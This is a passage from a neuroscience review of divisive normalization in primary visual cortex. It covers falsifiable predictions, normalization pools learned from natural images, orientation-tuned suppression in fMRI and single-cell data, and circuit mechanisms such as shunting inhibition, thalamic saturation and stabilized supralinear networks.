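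Sawada and Petrov (2016), in *Identifying Falsifiable Predictions of the Divisive Normalization Model of V1 Neurons*, give an example that involves the neuron's resting activity. For a single grating, their version of the equation amounts to

R = γ [Lc + β]₊^n / (σ^n + c^n)

The contrast c and the match L are defined as before, and the brackets stand for rectification. The baseline term β is now inside the brackets and may be positive or negative. A positive β makes the neuron fire even when the screen is blank, while a negative β acts as a threshold that the drive must exceed.

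A positive β has three visible effects in a simple cell:

- Light on an OFF region makes the weighted sum negative and lowers the firing below its resting rate, so the receptive field has inhibitory regions. A neuron that is silent at rest has no firing to lose.
- The response can supersaturate. With n = 2, it peaks at a contrast of σ²/β and then declines, because β becomes a smaller and smaller part of the numerator.
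- Tuning for stripe width widens as contrast falls, because β adds the same amount for well-matched and poorly matched gratings and matters most when the drive is weak. A negative β has the opposite effect, since at low contrast the poorly matched gratings no longer reach the threshold.

The table shows the results for σ = 20%, n = 2 and γ = 100, with β in the same units as contrast. The last two columns compare the preferred grating with one that matches the receptive field half as well (L = 0.5).

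| β | Blank screen | Preferred grating, 40% contrast | Preferred grating, 100% contrast | Half-matched response as a share of preferred, 10% contrast | The same, 80% contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 25 | 125 | 116 | 56% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 96 | 25% | 25% |
| −3 | 0 | 68 | 90 | 8% | 23% |

Sawada and Petrov therefore predict two groups of simple cells. Cells with inhibitory regions should supersaturate and have wider tuning at low contrast, while cells without them should not supersaturate and should have narrower tuning at low contrast. A simple cell that supersaturated but did not fire at rest would count against the model.

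The prediction is real but has gaps. With σ = 20%, a cell with a β between 0 and 4% has inhibitory regions, but its response would peak only at a contrast above 100%, so no experiment could show the decline. Supersaturation should therefore imply inhibitory regions, but the converse need not hold. Supersaturation also occurs, even with β = 0, when the exponent is larger in the pool than in the drive, so a defender of the model could explain away a cell that supersaturates without inhibitory regions. Testing that explanation would require further measurements to determine the exponents for the same cell. The parameters can also be treated as fixed only for a limited time, because prolonged viewing of plaids changed the suppression in some macaque cells. An experimenter would have to interleave the stimuli closely enough that adaptation affected all of them alike.

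### Learning the pool from natural images

Fixing the parameters in advance makes the model testable, but it requires assuming which neurons belong to the pool. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021) instead learned the pool from recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys looked at a fixed point while 7,250 greyscale images flashed over the neurons' receptive fields for 60 milliseconds each. A fifth were photographs, and the rest were artificial textures that shared some of the photographs' statistics.

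Recording from the whole pool is impossible, since an electrode picks up only a few of the neurons around it. Burg and colleagues got around this with a convolutional network, a kind of artificial network that applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Their network learned 32 filters, which stand in for the missing neurons. The rectified output of each filter is its drive D, and the network divides it by the outputs of all the filters:

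z_l = D_l^(n_l) / (σ_l^(n_l) + Σ_k p_kl D_k^(n_k))

Here z_l is the normalized output of filter l, and p_kl is the weight of filter k in filter l's pool. With 32 filters, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 such weights. Burg and colleagues fitted all of them, along with the filters, exponents and constants, by training the network to predict the recorded spike counts. The last stage predicts each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the normalized outputs. They did not allow negative weights in this sum, so that any suppression had to come from the division.

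With this many parameters, a close fit to the training data would be weak evidence for a model. The researchers therefore trained the models on 64% of the images, used 16% to choose between versions, and scored the models on the remaining 20%. Each score is the percentage of the explainable variance that the model accounted for.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
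| Subunit model: several filters per neuron, no division | 46.6% |
| Subunit model with an untuned pool | 48.9% |
| Subunit model with a learned pool | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network with three layers | 52.3% |

Letting each neuron combine several filters, which a model needs to describe complex cells, improves predictions by far the most. Division adds three percentage points. The three-layer network, a "black box" whose layers have no assigned biological meaning, still predicts better than any model with division. The model with a learned pool closes about half the gap between the subunit model and this network.

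The abstract of an earlier version of *Learning Divisive Normalization in Primary Visual Cortex* made a stronger claim, that the model had almost closed the gap to the three-layer network. Burg and colleagues probably softened it because the network's score rose from the published 49.8% to 52.3% when they tuned it as carefully as their own model. Neither complex cells nor division, at least in this form, can explain the remaining gap of 2.7 points, and they do not know what causes it.

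A gain of only three points, averaged over random images, can hide a large difference in how models behave. Burg and colleagues showed their trained models plaids, made by adding an orthogonal pattern to each model neuron's preferred one. In the model with a learned pool, the added pattern reduced the response by at least 10% in half of the cells, while the subunit model showed almost no suppression. Division therefore produced cross-orientation suppression, the main effect that physiologists had found with gratings, in a model trained on photographs and textures. The three-layer network also showed this suppression, in fewer cells, without built-in division, so the effect does not prove that a network contains an explicit division.

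The learned weights were less expected. Burg and colleagues multiplied each weight by its filter's average activity to get that filter's contribution to the denominator. Filters with preferred orientations within 45° of each other contributed 1.5 times as much to each other's normalization as filters further apart. The contribution fell steadily as the difference in orientation grew, and the most similar filters contributed 2.3 times as much as orthogonal ones. When the comparison used the filters' overall shapes instead of just their orientations, similar filters contributed 1.9 times as much as dissimilar ones.

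Burg and colleagues argue that the tuning is not an accident of fitting a model with more free weights, because accidental differences would not line up with orientation. The same pattern also appeared in all ten of their best models, which began training from different random values. The tuned model's advantage was statistically reliable across neurons but small. An untuned pool already gave 2.3 of the 3 points that division contributed, and learning the individual weights added the other 0.7.

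Earlier experiments had given hints of such tuning. In cats, A. B. Bonds found that most suppression was independent of orientation, but in three of 14 cells, masks near the preferred orientation suppressed responses more strongly. Such masks are hard to study because they also excite the cell. Carandini and colleagues found that an orientation-specific pool only marginally improved the fits to their macaque data, and concluded that their stimuli could not settle the question. Burg and colleagues suggest that their result differs because natural images have different statistics from gratings, or because much of the earlier work used cats. They also cite Schütt and Wichmann's model of how well people detect and compare faint patterns, which needed orientation-specific normalization to match human performance.

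Some evidence also suggests that a tuned pool would be useful. Iyer and Burge (2019), in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, simulated neurons whose normalization depended on the contrast in their own preferred features. The simulated responses had similar statistics for photographs and two kinds of random noise, and came close to the best possible sensitivity for telling natural images apart. The simulations address what a tuned pool could achieve but do not test whether V1 has one.

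The tuning that Burg and colleagues found applies within the receptive field. Their images were fully visible across only one degree of the visual field and faded to grey by two degrees, and they stopped counting spikes before most surround suppression would have developed. When they tested their model with gratings of increasing size, the largest reduced its responses by only 1.6% on average. In the standard account, the normalization pool is untuned within the receptive field but can be tuned in the surround, so their result challenges that account where the evidence for a broad pool had seemed strongest.

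### Curved and straight patterns in the human visual cortex

Patterns that extend well beyond the receptive field test the other half of the account. Fang and colleagues compared functional MRI responses to gratings, which had straight, parallel lines, and "snakes", which had curved lines that ran in all directions. The data came from four people, two of whom Kay and colleagues had scanned for their 2013 paper. Both textures had most of their detail at about three cycles per degree, and the comparison included several contrasts and line spacings.

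The snakes evoked responses about twice as large as the gratings did in visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Electrodes on the surface of the brain had shown the same difference in other people, so it is not an artifact of measuring blood flow.

An untuned pool cannot explain this result. Fang and colleagues first computed the contrast energy E at every position (x, y) in the image and for each of eight orientations θ. They then divided it:

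d(x, y, θ) = E(x, y, θ) / (σ + Z(x, y, θ))

In the untuned model, the divisor Z sums the energy at all orientations in the neighbourhood. The predicted response of a whole visual area is the sum of d over positions and orientations, raised to a power. If a snake pattern and a grating contain the same total energy, their numerators have the same sum and their denominators are about equal. The model therefore predicts roughly equal responses, whether the energy is at one orientation or spread over eight.

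Their orientation-tuned model changes only the weights inside Z. Energy at a filter's own orientation counts across the whole neighbourhood, while energy at other orientations counts only at the same position. A line's neighbours in a grating share its orientation and suppress it strongly, whereas its neighbours in a snake pattern mostly have other orientations and suppress it less.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that each position contains one unit of energy at a single orientation and that σ = 0.75. In a grating, all the neighbours match, so Z is 1 and each position contributes 1/1.75, or 0.57. In a snake pattern whose orientations are spread evenly over the eight channels, only an eighth of the neighbouring energy matches, so Z is 0.125 and each position contributes 1/0.875, or 1.14, twice as much as in the grating. If the energy falls to a tenth of a unit, the contributions are 0.118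 for the grating and 0.131 for the snake pattern, a difference of only 11%. With an untuned pool, both patterns give 0.57 at the higher energy and 0.118 at the lower.

The tuned model also predicts that responses to snakes should rise more steeply with contrast than responses to gratings. Fang and colleagues found this difference in the scans. They had designed the model to explain why snakes evoke larger responses on average, so the steeper rise is better evidence for it than the average difference. They also fitted the models to larger sets of 39 to 50 textures. In two of the people, responses increased from gratings to plaids to patterns with 16 orientations, as the tuned model predicts, while the untuned model predicts the same response to all three. Across people and visual areas, the tuned model explained between 55% and 77% of the variance in the larger sets. Extra flexibility does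 not account for this success, because both models had three free parameters and Fang and colleagues predicted the response to each texture from a fit to all the others.

The experiment provides less evidence about the size of the pool. Every texture looked much the same across the whole image, so changing the size of the surround in the model hardly affected the fit. Fang and colleagues also averaged the signal over each visual area and did not model the receptive fields of smaller groups of neurons. The tuned model had its greatest advantage in V2 and V3, and feedback from those areas may contribute some of the tuned suppression in V1.

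Another model divides by a term based on the standard deviation instead of a weighted sum. For each texture, it adds up the energy in each orientation channel and divides by σ plus the standard deviation across the eight channels. The standard deviation is large for a grating, which concentrates its energy in one channel, and smaller for snakes, which spread their energy across channels. This model predicted the scans slightly less well than the tuned surround did, but much better than the untuned pool.

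In recordings from single neurons in macaque V1, Cavanaugh and colleagues found cells in which the surround suppressed responses most when it matched the pattern in the centre, even if that pattern did not have the cell's preferred orientation. Fang and colleagues simulated this experiment with both models. The tuned-surround model is closer to the original equation and fits the scans better, but it did not reproduce this result. Its suppression was greatest when the surround had the cell's preferred orientation, whatever was in the centre. The standard-deviation model matched the recordings.

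The same difficulty arises with photographs. Fang and colleagues cite 2015 work by Coen-Cagli, Kohn and Schwartz, in which a normalization model described the responses of single neurons only if the strength of normalization depended on statistical relationships within the image. Fixed weights, even tuned ones, would not let normalization vary with the image in this way.

### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressive feature

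If pools favour similar neurons, a cell's suppression should depend on the suppressing pattern's appearance as well as its contrast. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) searched for the patterns that suppress individual neurons most. They used recordings from 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex features. The monkeys viewed 7,500 to 15,000 natural images per session.

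Even that many pictures cover only a small part of what a neuron might respond to, so Karantzas and colleagues trained "digital twins", artificial networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image. They kept the twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with a neuron's average responses to images held back from training. This left 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. To find the images that would excite each neuron most and least, they ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins. They also altered an image of random noise step by step until the predicted response was as high or as low as possible.

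Many neurons in both areas fired at an appreciable rate while the screen was grey. In these neurons, one visual feature raised firing above the resting rate and another lowered it. Between the two extremes, the response changed roughly in proportion to how much an image resembled one feature or the other. Karantzas and colleagues call this dual-feature selectivity, and also found it in mouse visual cortex. They contrast it with "blanket" inhibition, which suppresses neurons regardless of the features they prefer.

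A simple cell with a positive β is expected to have a suppressive feature, because light on its OFF regions lowers its firing below the resting rate. This effect arises entirely in the numerator, so it would occur with any normalization pool or without division.

A complex cell is a better test because its drive comes from squared filter outputs and cannot be negative. In the normalization model, only the denominator can therefore push its firing below the resting rate. If the pool is untuned, patterns that don't drive the cell but excite the pool equally should suppress the cell equally. If a particular feature suppressed the cell more than other such patterns did, that would be evidence for a tuned pool, or for inhibition that the normalization equation leaves out.

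The proviso is hard to satisfy. Karantzas and colleagues gave all the images the same overall contrast within each neuron's receptive field, but they acknowledge that this does not fully equalize effective contrast for nonlinear cells. One pattern may excite the pool more than another of equal contrast because more of the pool's neurons prefer the width of its stripes. Their search also concentrated on the less selective neurons, because suppression can barely reduce the firing of a neuron that is almost silent at rest. Their work makes feature-specific suppression more plausible across much of the visual cortex, and they suggest that it could support a selective form of normalization. They did not measure the weights of a normalization pool, which Burg and colleagues tried to do with their learned model.

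### What remains of the single broad pool

In Heeger's simulation, cells that differed only in orientation had the same divisor. The simulated pool included neurons of every orientation and weighted them equally. Including every orientation has held up well within the receptive field, but equal weighting now looks like an approximation. In the model that Burg and colleagues trained, orthogonal filters still contributed about 43% as much as the most similar ones, and a pool with equal weights gave about three quarters of the benefit of division.

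The approximation matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose that a plaid combines a grating of 80% contrast with an orthogonal grating of 40%, that one neuron prefers each orientation, and that σ = 20% and n = 2. If the pool weights all orientations equally, the neurons fire 76 and 19 spikes per second, a ratio of 4 to 1, the same as the ratio of the squared contrasts. If the pool is tuned so that orthogonal orientations have a weight of 0.43, the responses are about 85 and 34. The response to the weaker grating increases more, so the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1.

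This conflicts with the cat recordings of Busse and colleagues. For their plaid of 50% and 12% contrast, the equal-weight formula already gave the weaker grating too much influence (0.18, against a measured 0.02), and reducing the weight of orthogonal orientations to 0.43 would raise the prediction to about 0.34. The conflict may not be serious, because the recordings differ in species and stimuli, but a pool learned from photographs in monkeys does not necessarily improve predictions for gratings in cats.

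The normalization model needs a larger revision to account for the surround. Energy at a matching orientation suppresses more there, and much of this effect can be described by a model that still divides a neuron's drive by a constant plus pooled activity, with fixed but unequal weights in the pool. Cells whose suppression follows the pattern in the centre are harder to explain this way, because the weights would have to change with the image. Another model still uses division but replaces the weighted sum with a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues describe one way V2 neurons could compute this standard deviation from V1 outputs, but they did not test the proposed circuit.

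Researchers have not yet agreed on which neurons contribute to the divisor and with what weights. Sawada and Petrov's software runs on any greyscale image, but its standard parameters came from experiments that mostly used simple patterns. Fang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a standard V1 model with settled parameters did not really exist.

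## Circuit experiments: what carries out the division

A V1 neuron adds up currents and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, and no part of it obviously computes a ratio. Physiologists have proposed several ways the visual system could still produce responses that look divided. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) list three explanations of cross-orientation suppression: inhibition within the cortex, synapses from the thalamus that weaken with use, and nonlinear responses earlier in the pathway. Theorists have since added networks in which inhibition restrains strong mutual excitation. All of these mechanisms can produce similar firing rates for gratings, so experimenters have had to block receptors, cool or silence patches of cortex, and measure currents inside single cells to tell them apart.

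### Shunting inhibition

Carandini and colleagues built their 1997 model around a change in the conductance of the cell membrane, which shunting inhibition could supply. A shunting synapse opens channels that carry almost no current while the membrane is at rest, so it barely changes the resting voltage. The open channels do, however, let other currents leak away. By Ohm's law, a steady input current I changes the voltage by V = I/g, where g is the conductance. If the normalization pool adds a conductance P to the resting conductance g₀, the voltage becomes

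V = I / (g₀ + P)

This has the form of the normalization equation with an exponent of 1 and g₀ in place of σ. A current of 100 picoamperes changes the voltage by 10 millivolts when the conductance is 10 nanosiemens, but by only 2.5 millivolts when the pool adds another 30 nanosiemens.

Shunting should also speed up responses, as in the 1997 model, by shortening the membrane's time constant, C/g. Raising the contrast lowers the gain and speeds up the responses of cells in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. Evidence from inside V1 cells is mixed. Their conductance rises with contrast, but the rise depends on the grating's orientation, whereas an untuned pool would raise it equally for all orientations.

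Gary Holt and Christof Koch raised a more basic objection in 1997. Ohm's law describes a voltage that settles, but the voltage of a firing neuron never does. In a simple model neuron, it climbs from 0 to a threshold θ, the neuron fires, and the voltage drops back to 0. During rapid firing the voltage averages about θ/2, so the leak carries away a current of about gθ/2, however strong the input is. The rest of the input charges the membrane, and the firing rate is

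f ≈ (I − gθ/2) / (Cθ) = I/(Cθ) − g/(2C)

The conductance appears only in the subtracted term. Suppose an input would make a neuron with no leak fire 100 times per second. With a leak that gives the membrane a time constant of 100 milliseconds, the neuron fires 95 times per second. Quadrupling the conductance lowers this to 78. If the input is twice as strong, the same change lowers the rate from 195 to 179. The neuron loses about 16 spikes per second in both cases, although quadrupling the conductance divides the steady-state voltage by four. This subtraction does not match the masking data.

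The reply to Holt and Koch is that shunting can divide firing rates if the added conductance fluctuates, as it would if it came from many irregularly firing neurons. Chance, Abbott and Reyes (2002) imitated the constant barrage of excitation and inhibition that a neuron receives in a living brain by injecting it into cells in slices of rat cortex. When they increased excitation and inhibition together, keeping them in balance, the cells' firing rates rose less steeply with the input. The extra conductance had a subtractive effect, but the extra noise offset it by pushing the voltage over the threshold more often, leaving a change in slope.

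Shunting is therefore possible in principle, but a drug experiment counts against it as the cause of saturation and masking. Fast inhibition in the cortex acts mainly through GABA-A receptors. If it supplied the denominator, blocking the receptors should remove the pool's effect, so responses would keep rising with contrast and masks would stop suppressing them. Katzner, Busse and Carandini (2011), in *GABA(A) Inhibition Controls Response Gain in Visual Cortex*, released the blocker gabazine from a fine pipette near the cells they were recording in cat V1. Responses grew by as much as 300%, and selectivity for orientation and direction fell slightly, often because the cells responded more to every orientation. Contrast saturation and cross-orientation suppression did not change. In the equation, the drug raised γ without changing σ or the pool.

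The drug reached only cells near the pipette, so the experiment is good evidence that GABA-A inhibition arriving at the recorded cell does not carry out the division. It is weaker evidence against a role for the rest of the cortex, because a mask could also act by silencing distant neurons that normally excite the cell. The result also does not carry over to other animals, since inhibition of the incoming nerve terminals does appear to produce normalization in the fruit fly's olfactory system.

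### Suppression that begins before the cortex

A synapse that fires often runs short of transmitter, and this depression can imitate division without any inhibition. Suppose that each incoming spike releases a fraction U of the transmitter available, and that the supply recovers with a time constant τ. At a steady rate of r spikes per second, the available fraction settles at 1/(1 + Uτr). The current reaching the next cell is then proportional to

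r / (σ + r), with σ = 1/(Uτ)

Geniculate cells have roughly circular receptive fields and respond to gratings of any orientation, so a mask makes them fire faster too. If σ is 20 spikes per second, raising a cell's rate from 20 to 60 lowers each spike's effect from a half to a quarter of its maximum. The mask thus weakens the signal the V1 neuron receives about the test grating, even if the mask alone does not excite that neuron.

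Carandini and his co-workers proposed this explanation in 2002. Experiments in cats supported it with masks that evoked little or no cortical response. If cortical inhibition caused the suppression, these masks should have suppressed responses only weakly, but they remained effective. Prolonged viewing of a mask reduces V1 responses much more than geniculate ones, yet it also left the mask's suppressive effect largely intact.

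Both results suggest a source before the cortex, but neither is specific to depression. Later measurements showed that these synapses depress too little to explain the amount of masking. Depression also cannot explain how a mask shown to one eye suppresses the response to a test shown to the other, because the signals from the two eyes reach V1 through different geniculate cells. Nor can it explain surround suppression, because the surround excites inputs that don't drive the neuron.

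Nicholas Priebe and David Ferster offered a simpler account in 2006. A simple cell sums the responses of a row of geniculate cells along its preferred orientation. A grating at that orientation reaches them all at the same time, so their responses rise and fall together. An orthogonal grating reaches them one after another, so their contributions cancel. When the two gratings appear together, they reinforce each other at some places in the row and cancel at others.

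The result looks like suppression because geniculate responses saturate as contrast rises. Suppose that each grating has 40% contrast, and that the gratings reinforce each other at half of the geniculate cells and cancel at the other half. The plaid then has a contrast of 80% at the first half and zero at the second. If a cell's response is c/(c + 40%), where c is contrast, the test alone evokes 0.5 in every cell. The plaid evokes 0.67 in half of the cells and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.33, so the input to the V1 cell falls by a third. If responses were proportional to contrast, the average would be the same for the plaid as for the test alone, and there would be no suppression.

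The spike threshold then enlarges the effect, because firing rises faster than voltage. If firing follows the cube of the input, cutting the input by one third cuts firing by 70%. In this account, no neuron inhibits another or measures the activity of a pool. Recordings from the cat's geniculate nucleus in the same year showed that its cells saturate consistently. This saturation, the threshold in V1, and the fact that geniculate firing rates cannot fall below zero could together account for most of the masking in cat V1.

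### Silencing the cortex in mice

*Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1* (Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld, 2022) tested the thalamic account more directly. Mouse V1 was a hard case for that account because some mouse neurons fire more to a plaid than to either grating, and existing explanations covered only suppression. The study measured the effect with a masking index, (P − S)/(P + S), where P is the response to the plaid and S is the sum of the responses to the two gratings alone. The average index was −0.44 across 1,426 neurons imaged in awake mice. If a neuron has that index, its response to the plaid is about 39% of the sum.

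They then used light to activate parvalbumin cells, a common type of inhibitory neuron. This silenced the surrounding excitatory neurons and left the recorded cell with little input except from the thalamus. They held the cell's voltage at −70 millivolts to measure that input as a current. The average masking index of the current was −0.23 with the cortex silenced and −0.22 with it active. In 11 of the 12 cells with a clear effect, the mask changed the current in the same direction with the cortex silenced as with it active.

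The result of prolonged viewing was less clear. After two minutes of exposure to the mask, neurons that preferred it almost stopped responding to it. In neurons that the mask had suppressed, the index moved from −0.61 to −0.37. Barbera and colleagues consider this change small compared with the loss of the response to the mask. Some of the change is also expected because they had sorted the neurons by the sign of the first measurement, and extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again. But a change of this size is still compatible with some contribution from the cortex, and the silencing experiment is the stronger evidence.

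They explain the neurons that prefer plaids by the geometry of their inputs. A sharply tuned neuron gathers input from an extended row of geniculate cells, so the places where the gratings reinforce and cancel each other average out. In a weakly tuned neuron, the inputs overlap more, and the response depends on where they fall on the plaid. If so, sliding the mask by a fraction of a cycle should turn suppression into facilitation. The mask's position significantly changed the responses of 57% of 814 imaged neurons, and some switched from suppression to facilitation. The sum of the voltage responses to each grating alone predicted the size of the response to the plaid with a correlation of 0.82.

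Such facilitation is consistent with the normalization equation, because both gratings contribute to the numerator for a weakly tuned neuron. Barbera and colleagues accept the model as a compact description of rules that the feedforward circuit implements, but they reject Heeger's original circuit, in which cortical neurons supply the suppression.

Parvalbumin cells are good candidates for the normalization pool because they are broadly tuned. But a plaid suppressed them about as much as it suppressed excitatory neurons, whereas cells that supply the divisor should respond more to a plaid than to a single grating. The position of the mask affected only 22 of the 108 parvalbumin cells, so these cells could not have produced the changes that depended on position.

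### What the cortex adds

Silencing V1 left masking almost unchanged in mice, but the cortex does affect masking in animals whose V1 has an orientation map. In cats, most of the map consists of domains in which neighbouring neurons prefer similar orientations. The domains meet at "pinwheel centres", around which every orientation occurs within a short distance. Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, recorded along rows of 32 electrodes and found stronger saturation and masking inside the domains than near the pinwheel centres. The thalamic account does not predict this difference, because it does not include any effect of a neuron's neighbours.

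Across 303 recording sites, the uniformity of the neighbourhood correlated with the strength of masking at about 0.35, so it accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in masking. This fits the view of Koch and colleagues that the cortex adjusts a suppression that begins earlier in the visual pathway. In their model, neurons excite their neighbours, which sharpens tuning inside a domain, where nearby neurons prefer similar orientations, and broadens it near a pinwheel centre, where preferences differ. When they replaced this excitation with divisive normalization by the surrounding neurons, the model produced the wrong pattern of tuning and masking. Normalization by nearby cortical neurons is therefore a poor explanation of masking, even where the cortex contributes to it.

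An experiment in ferrets bypassed the thalamus by projecting patterns of light onto V1 to activate groups of neurons that shared a preferred orientation, while recording from 23 cells. An orthogonal grating on the screen suppressed the response to a preferred grating at all contrasts, but using light to activate neurons that preferred the orthogonal orientation suppressed it much less. Weakly firing cells added the two inputs, while strongly firing cells responded with less than the sum. The ferret cortex evidently can normalize, but too weakly between orientations to explain visual masking. The comparison is imperfect because the light also activated neurons that the grating would have left silent, and the activity it evoked spread to neurons preferring other orientations.

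### The stabilized supralinear network

The cortex can also suppress a neuron by withdrawing excitation from it. Tatsuo Sato and colleagues reported in 2016 that activating a distant part of mouse V1 normalized the responses of local neurons, and that the neurons mainly lost excitation instead of gaining inhibition. This is hard to explain by direct inhibition alone, but easier if most of a neuron's excitation comes from other cortical neurons, which are themselves suppressed.

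The stabilized supralinear network, which Kenneth Miller and his collaborators developed, is a model of such a circuit. It has excitatory and inhibitory cells, each of which responds to its net input with a power law, so that a cell becomes more sensitive the more active it is. For one population of each type,

r_E = k [c + W_EE r_E − W_EI r_I]₊^n

r_I = k [c + W_IE r_E − W_II r_I]₊^n

Here c is the external input, r_E and r_I are the firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells, and W_EI is the strength of the connections to excitatory cells from inhibitory ones. The other weights follow the same pattern, and the brackets again stand for rectification. The table gives the steady firing rates for k = 0.04, n = 2, W_EE = 1.25, W_EI = 0.65, W_IE = 1.2 and W_II = 0.5.

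| Outside input c | Excitatory rate | Inhibitory rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 39 | 58 |
| 40 | 65 | 125 |
| 80 | 81 | 210 |

At low input the cells barely affect one another, and their responses mostly follow the power law. Doubling the input from 5 to 10 multiplies the excitatory rate by six. As the rates rise, each cell becomes more sensitive to the others, and the excitatory cells would drive each other to ever higher rates if inhibition did not rise too. With this inhibitory feedback, doubling the input from 40 to 80 raises the excitatory rate by only 24%.

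The algebra shows why the responses level off. If the net input kept growing in proportion to c, the rates would grow as c², and the signals within the network would soon dwarf the input from outside. Excitation and inhibition must therefore nearly cancel at high input. Setting both net inputs to zero gives

r_E ≈ c (W_II − W_EI) / (W_EI W_IE − W_EE W_II)

In the example, the denominator is positive, but W_II is smaller than W_EI, so the result is negative. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the excitatory cells' rates cannot keep rising in proportion to the input. They level off and, at very high input, decline. Other weights would give a network that never saturates. This circuit only approximates the normalization equation, but theorists have also designed recurrent circuits that compute it exactly.

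The network predicts, surprisingly, that extra input to the inhibitory cells can lower their own firing rate. At c = 40, adding an input of 4 to these cells alone lowers the excitatory rate from 65 to about 42 and the inhibitory rate from 125 to about 92. The inhibitory rate falls because these cells lose more excitation from the suppressed excitatory cells than they gain from the extra input. In ferrets, stimulating inhibitory neurons with light lowered the firing of some and raised that of others, so the evidence that real circuits behave this way is suggestive but not uniform.

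Barbera and colleagues count their recordings against this network as an explanation of masking. They took it to predict weaker suppression in inhibitory cells than in excitatory cells, but found the same average amount in both. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex*, a 2025 preprint, used calcium imaging in mice to show that suppression of parvalbumin cells was briefly weaker because subcortical input changed over time. A measurement averaged over the whole response could miss such a brief difference. The preprint also links the strength of suppression to both subcortical and local cortical inputs, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to either alone.

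### Circuits for surround suppression

The evidence for recurrent networks is stronger in surround suppression. Intracellular recordings in V1 show that a surround reduces both the excitation and the inhibition a cell receives. A pool that acted by adding inhibition would increase the inhibition instead. The example above reproduces both reductions if we assume that a surround mainly excites the inhibitory cells.

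Obeid and Miller (2025), in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, tested whether a large network could reproduce this fall in inhibition along with two facts about orientation. First, a surround suppresses a cell most strongly when it has the same orientation as the pattern in the centre, even if the cell prefers another orientation. Cavanaugh and colleagues found this in macaques, and the fixed, tuned pool of Fang and colleagues failed to reproduce it. Second, when the centre of the receptive field contains a plaid, a surround that shares the orientation of one of the plaid's two gratings mainly suppresses the response to that grating.

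Their network had 5,625 excitatory and 5,625 inhibitory cells on a grid that represented 8 by 8 millimetres of cortex. Only the excitatory cells had long-range connections, which favoured cells of similar orientation. The model consistently reproduced the fall in inhibition and the selective effect on plaids. It reproduced the matching of surround to centre only qualitatively, and only with strong connections between nearby cells of different orientations. Those connections let the centre pattern influence cells that prefer other orientations. Removing this feature abolished the matching effect but not the effect on plaids, so the two may have different causes.

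Suppression in the network can thus depend on the pattern in the centre without any change in the connections. But a network of this type does not necessarily reproduce the recordings. In an earlier two-dimensional version, a surround increased the inhibition that cells received. To correct this, Obeid and Miller needed strong local connections. They also needed excitatory connections to inhibitory cells to become stronger with distance, relative to those between excitatory cells. Nobody has measured whether real connections follow this rule. The model has many parameters, and Obeid and Miller call their conclusions about which ones matter tentative.

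The model also leaves open whether the surround's influence travels through connections within V1 or through later visual areas and back. Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014), in *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*, examined the second route by cooling parts of V2 and V3 in two awake macaques until visual activity there stopped. They measured the responses of 64 single cells or small clusters in V1 to gratings of different sizes. Cooling mostly raised the responses, especially to gratings that extended beyond the receptive field.

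They fitted the results with a version of the equation for a grating of diameter x:

R(x) = R₀ + k_D A(x, w_D)² / (1 + k_N A(x, w_N)²)

R₀ is the resting rate. A is the area that the grating covers under a bell-shaped curve of width w, so it grows with the grating and then levels off. The drive and the pool each have their own width, w, and gain, k. In the fits, a smaller pool width, w_N, accounted for most of the change under cooling. If feedback set the overall strength of the division, cooling should have lowered the pool's gain, k_N. Changing the contrast altered the gains, and cooling did not affect how responses to small gratings grew with contrast. Feedback from V2 and V3 therefore seems to widen the pool without setting how responses saturate inside the receptive field.

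This conclusion depends on the model being right. Nassi and colleagues assumed that the suppression was divisive, and fitted eight parameters to 12 to 18 measurements per cell. The finding that cooling increases responses to large gratings is more secure than the interpretation that it narrows the normalization pool. However, the unchanged contrast curves support the same separation without relying on that fit.

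The layers of V1 may also differ in how their suppression arises. Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing*, modelled mouse V1 and concluded that neurons in its upper layers inherit most of their surround suppression from layer 4, which receives much of the input from the thalamus. In their model, feedback drives neurons that respond to a grey hole in a large grating. Obeid and Miller attributed surround suppression to connections within the upper layers, but they modelled animals with orientation maps, which mice lack. Both models could therefore be correct for the animals they describe.

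### Why normalization is stronger in some neurons than in others

An equation can describe how normalization strength varies between neurons by giving each neuron its own constants, but a circuit model should explain where the variation comes from. In *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of spiking neurons that received input from V1 and represented a later visual area, either V4 or the motion area MT. They showed the network two small gratings side by side and computed each neuron's normalization index, which is the sum of its responses to the gratings alone divided by its response to both. An index of 1 means the neuron adds the responses, and a larger index means stronger normalization.

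Most of the model neurons had indices between 1 and 2, similar to neurons recorded in macaque V4 and MT. The average resulted from the firing rates of the two V1 input populations, each of which fired at 5 spikes per second without a grating and at 10 with one. The total input was therefore 15 for each grating alone and 20 for both, and (15 + 15)/20 is 1.5, close to the most common index. A neuron that only added its inputs would also have this index, because the sum of the two separate responses counts the resting activity twice. An index above 1 is therefore weak evidence of division unless the experimenter accounts for the resting rate of the inputs.

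The input from V1 explained little of the spread around this average. Across 8,663 model neurons, the normalization index of a neuron's firing correlated weakly with the same index for its input from V1 (0.19) and for the excitation from its neighbours (0.22), but strongly and negatively with the index for the inhibition from its neighbours (−0.70). Neurons with strong normalization received relatively more inhibition when both gratings appeared. Networks with weak internal connections produced a much narrower range of normalization strengths.

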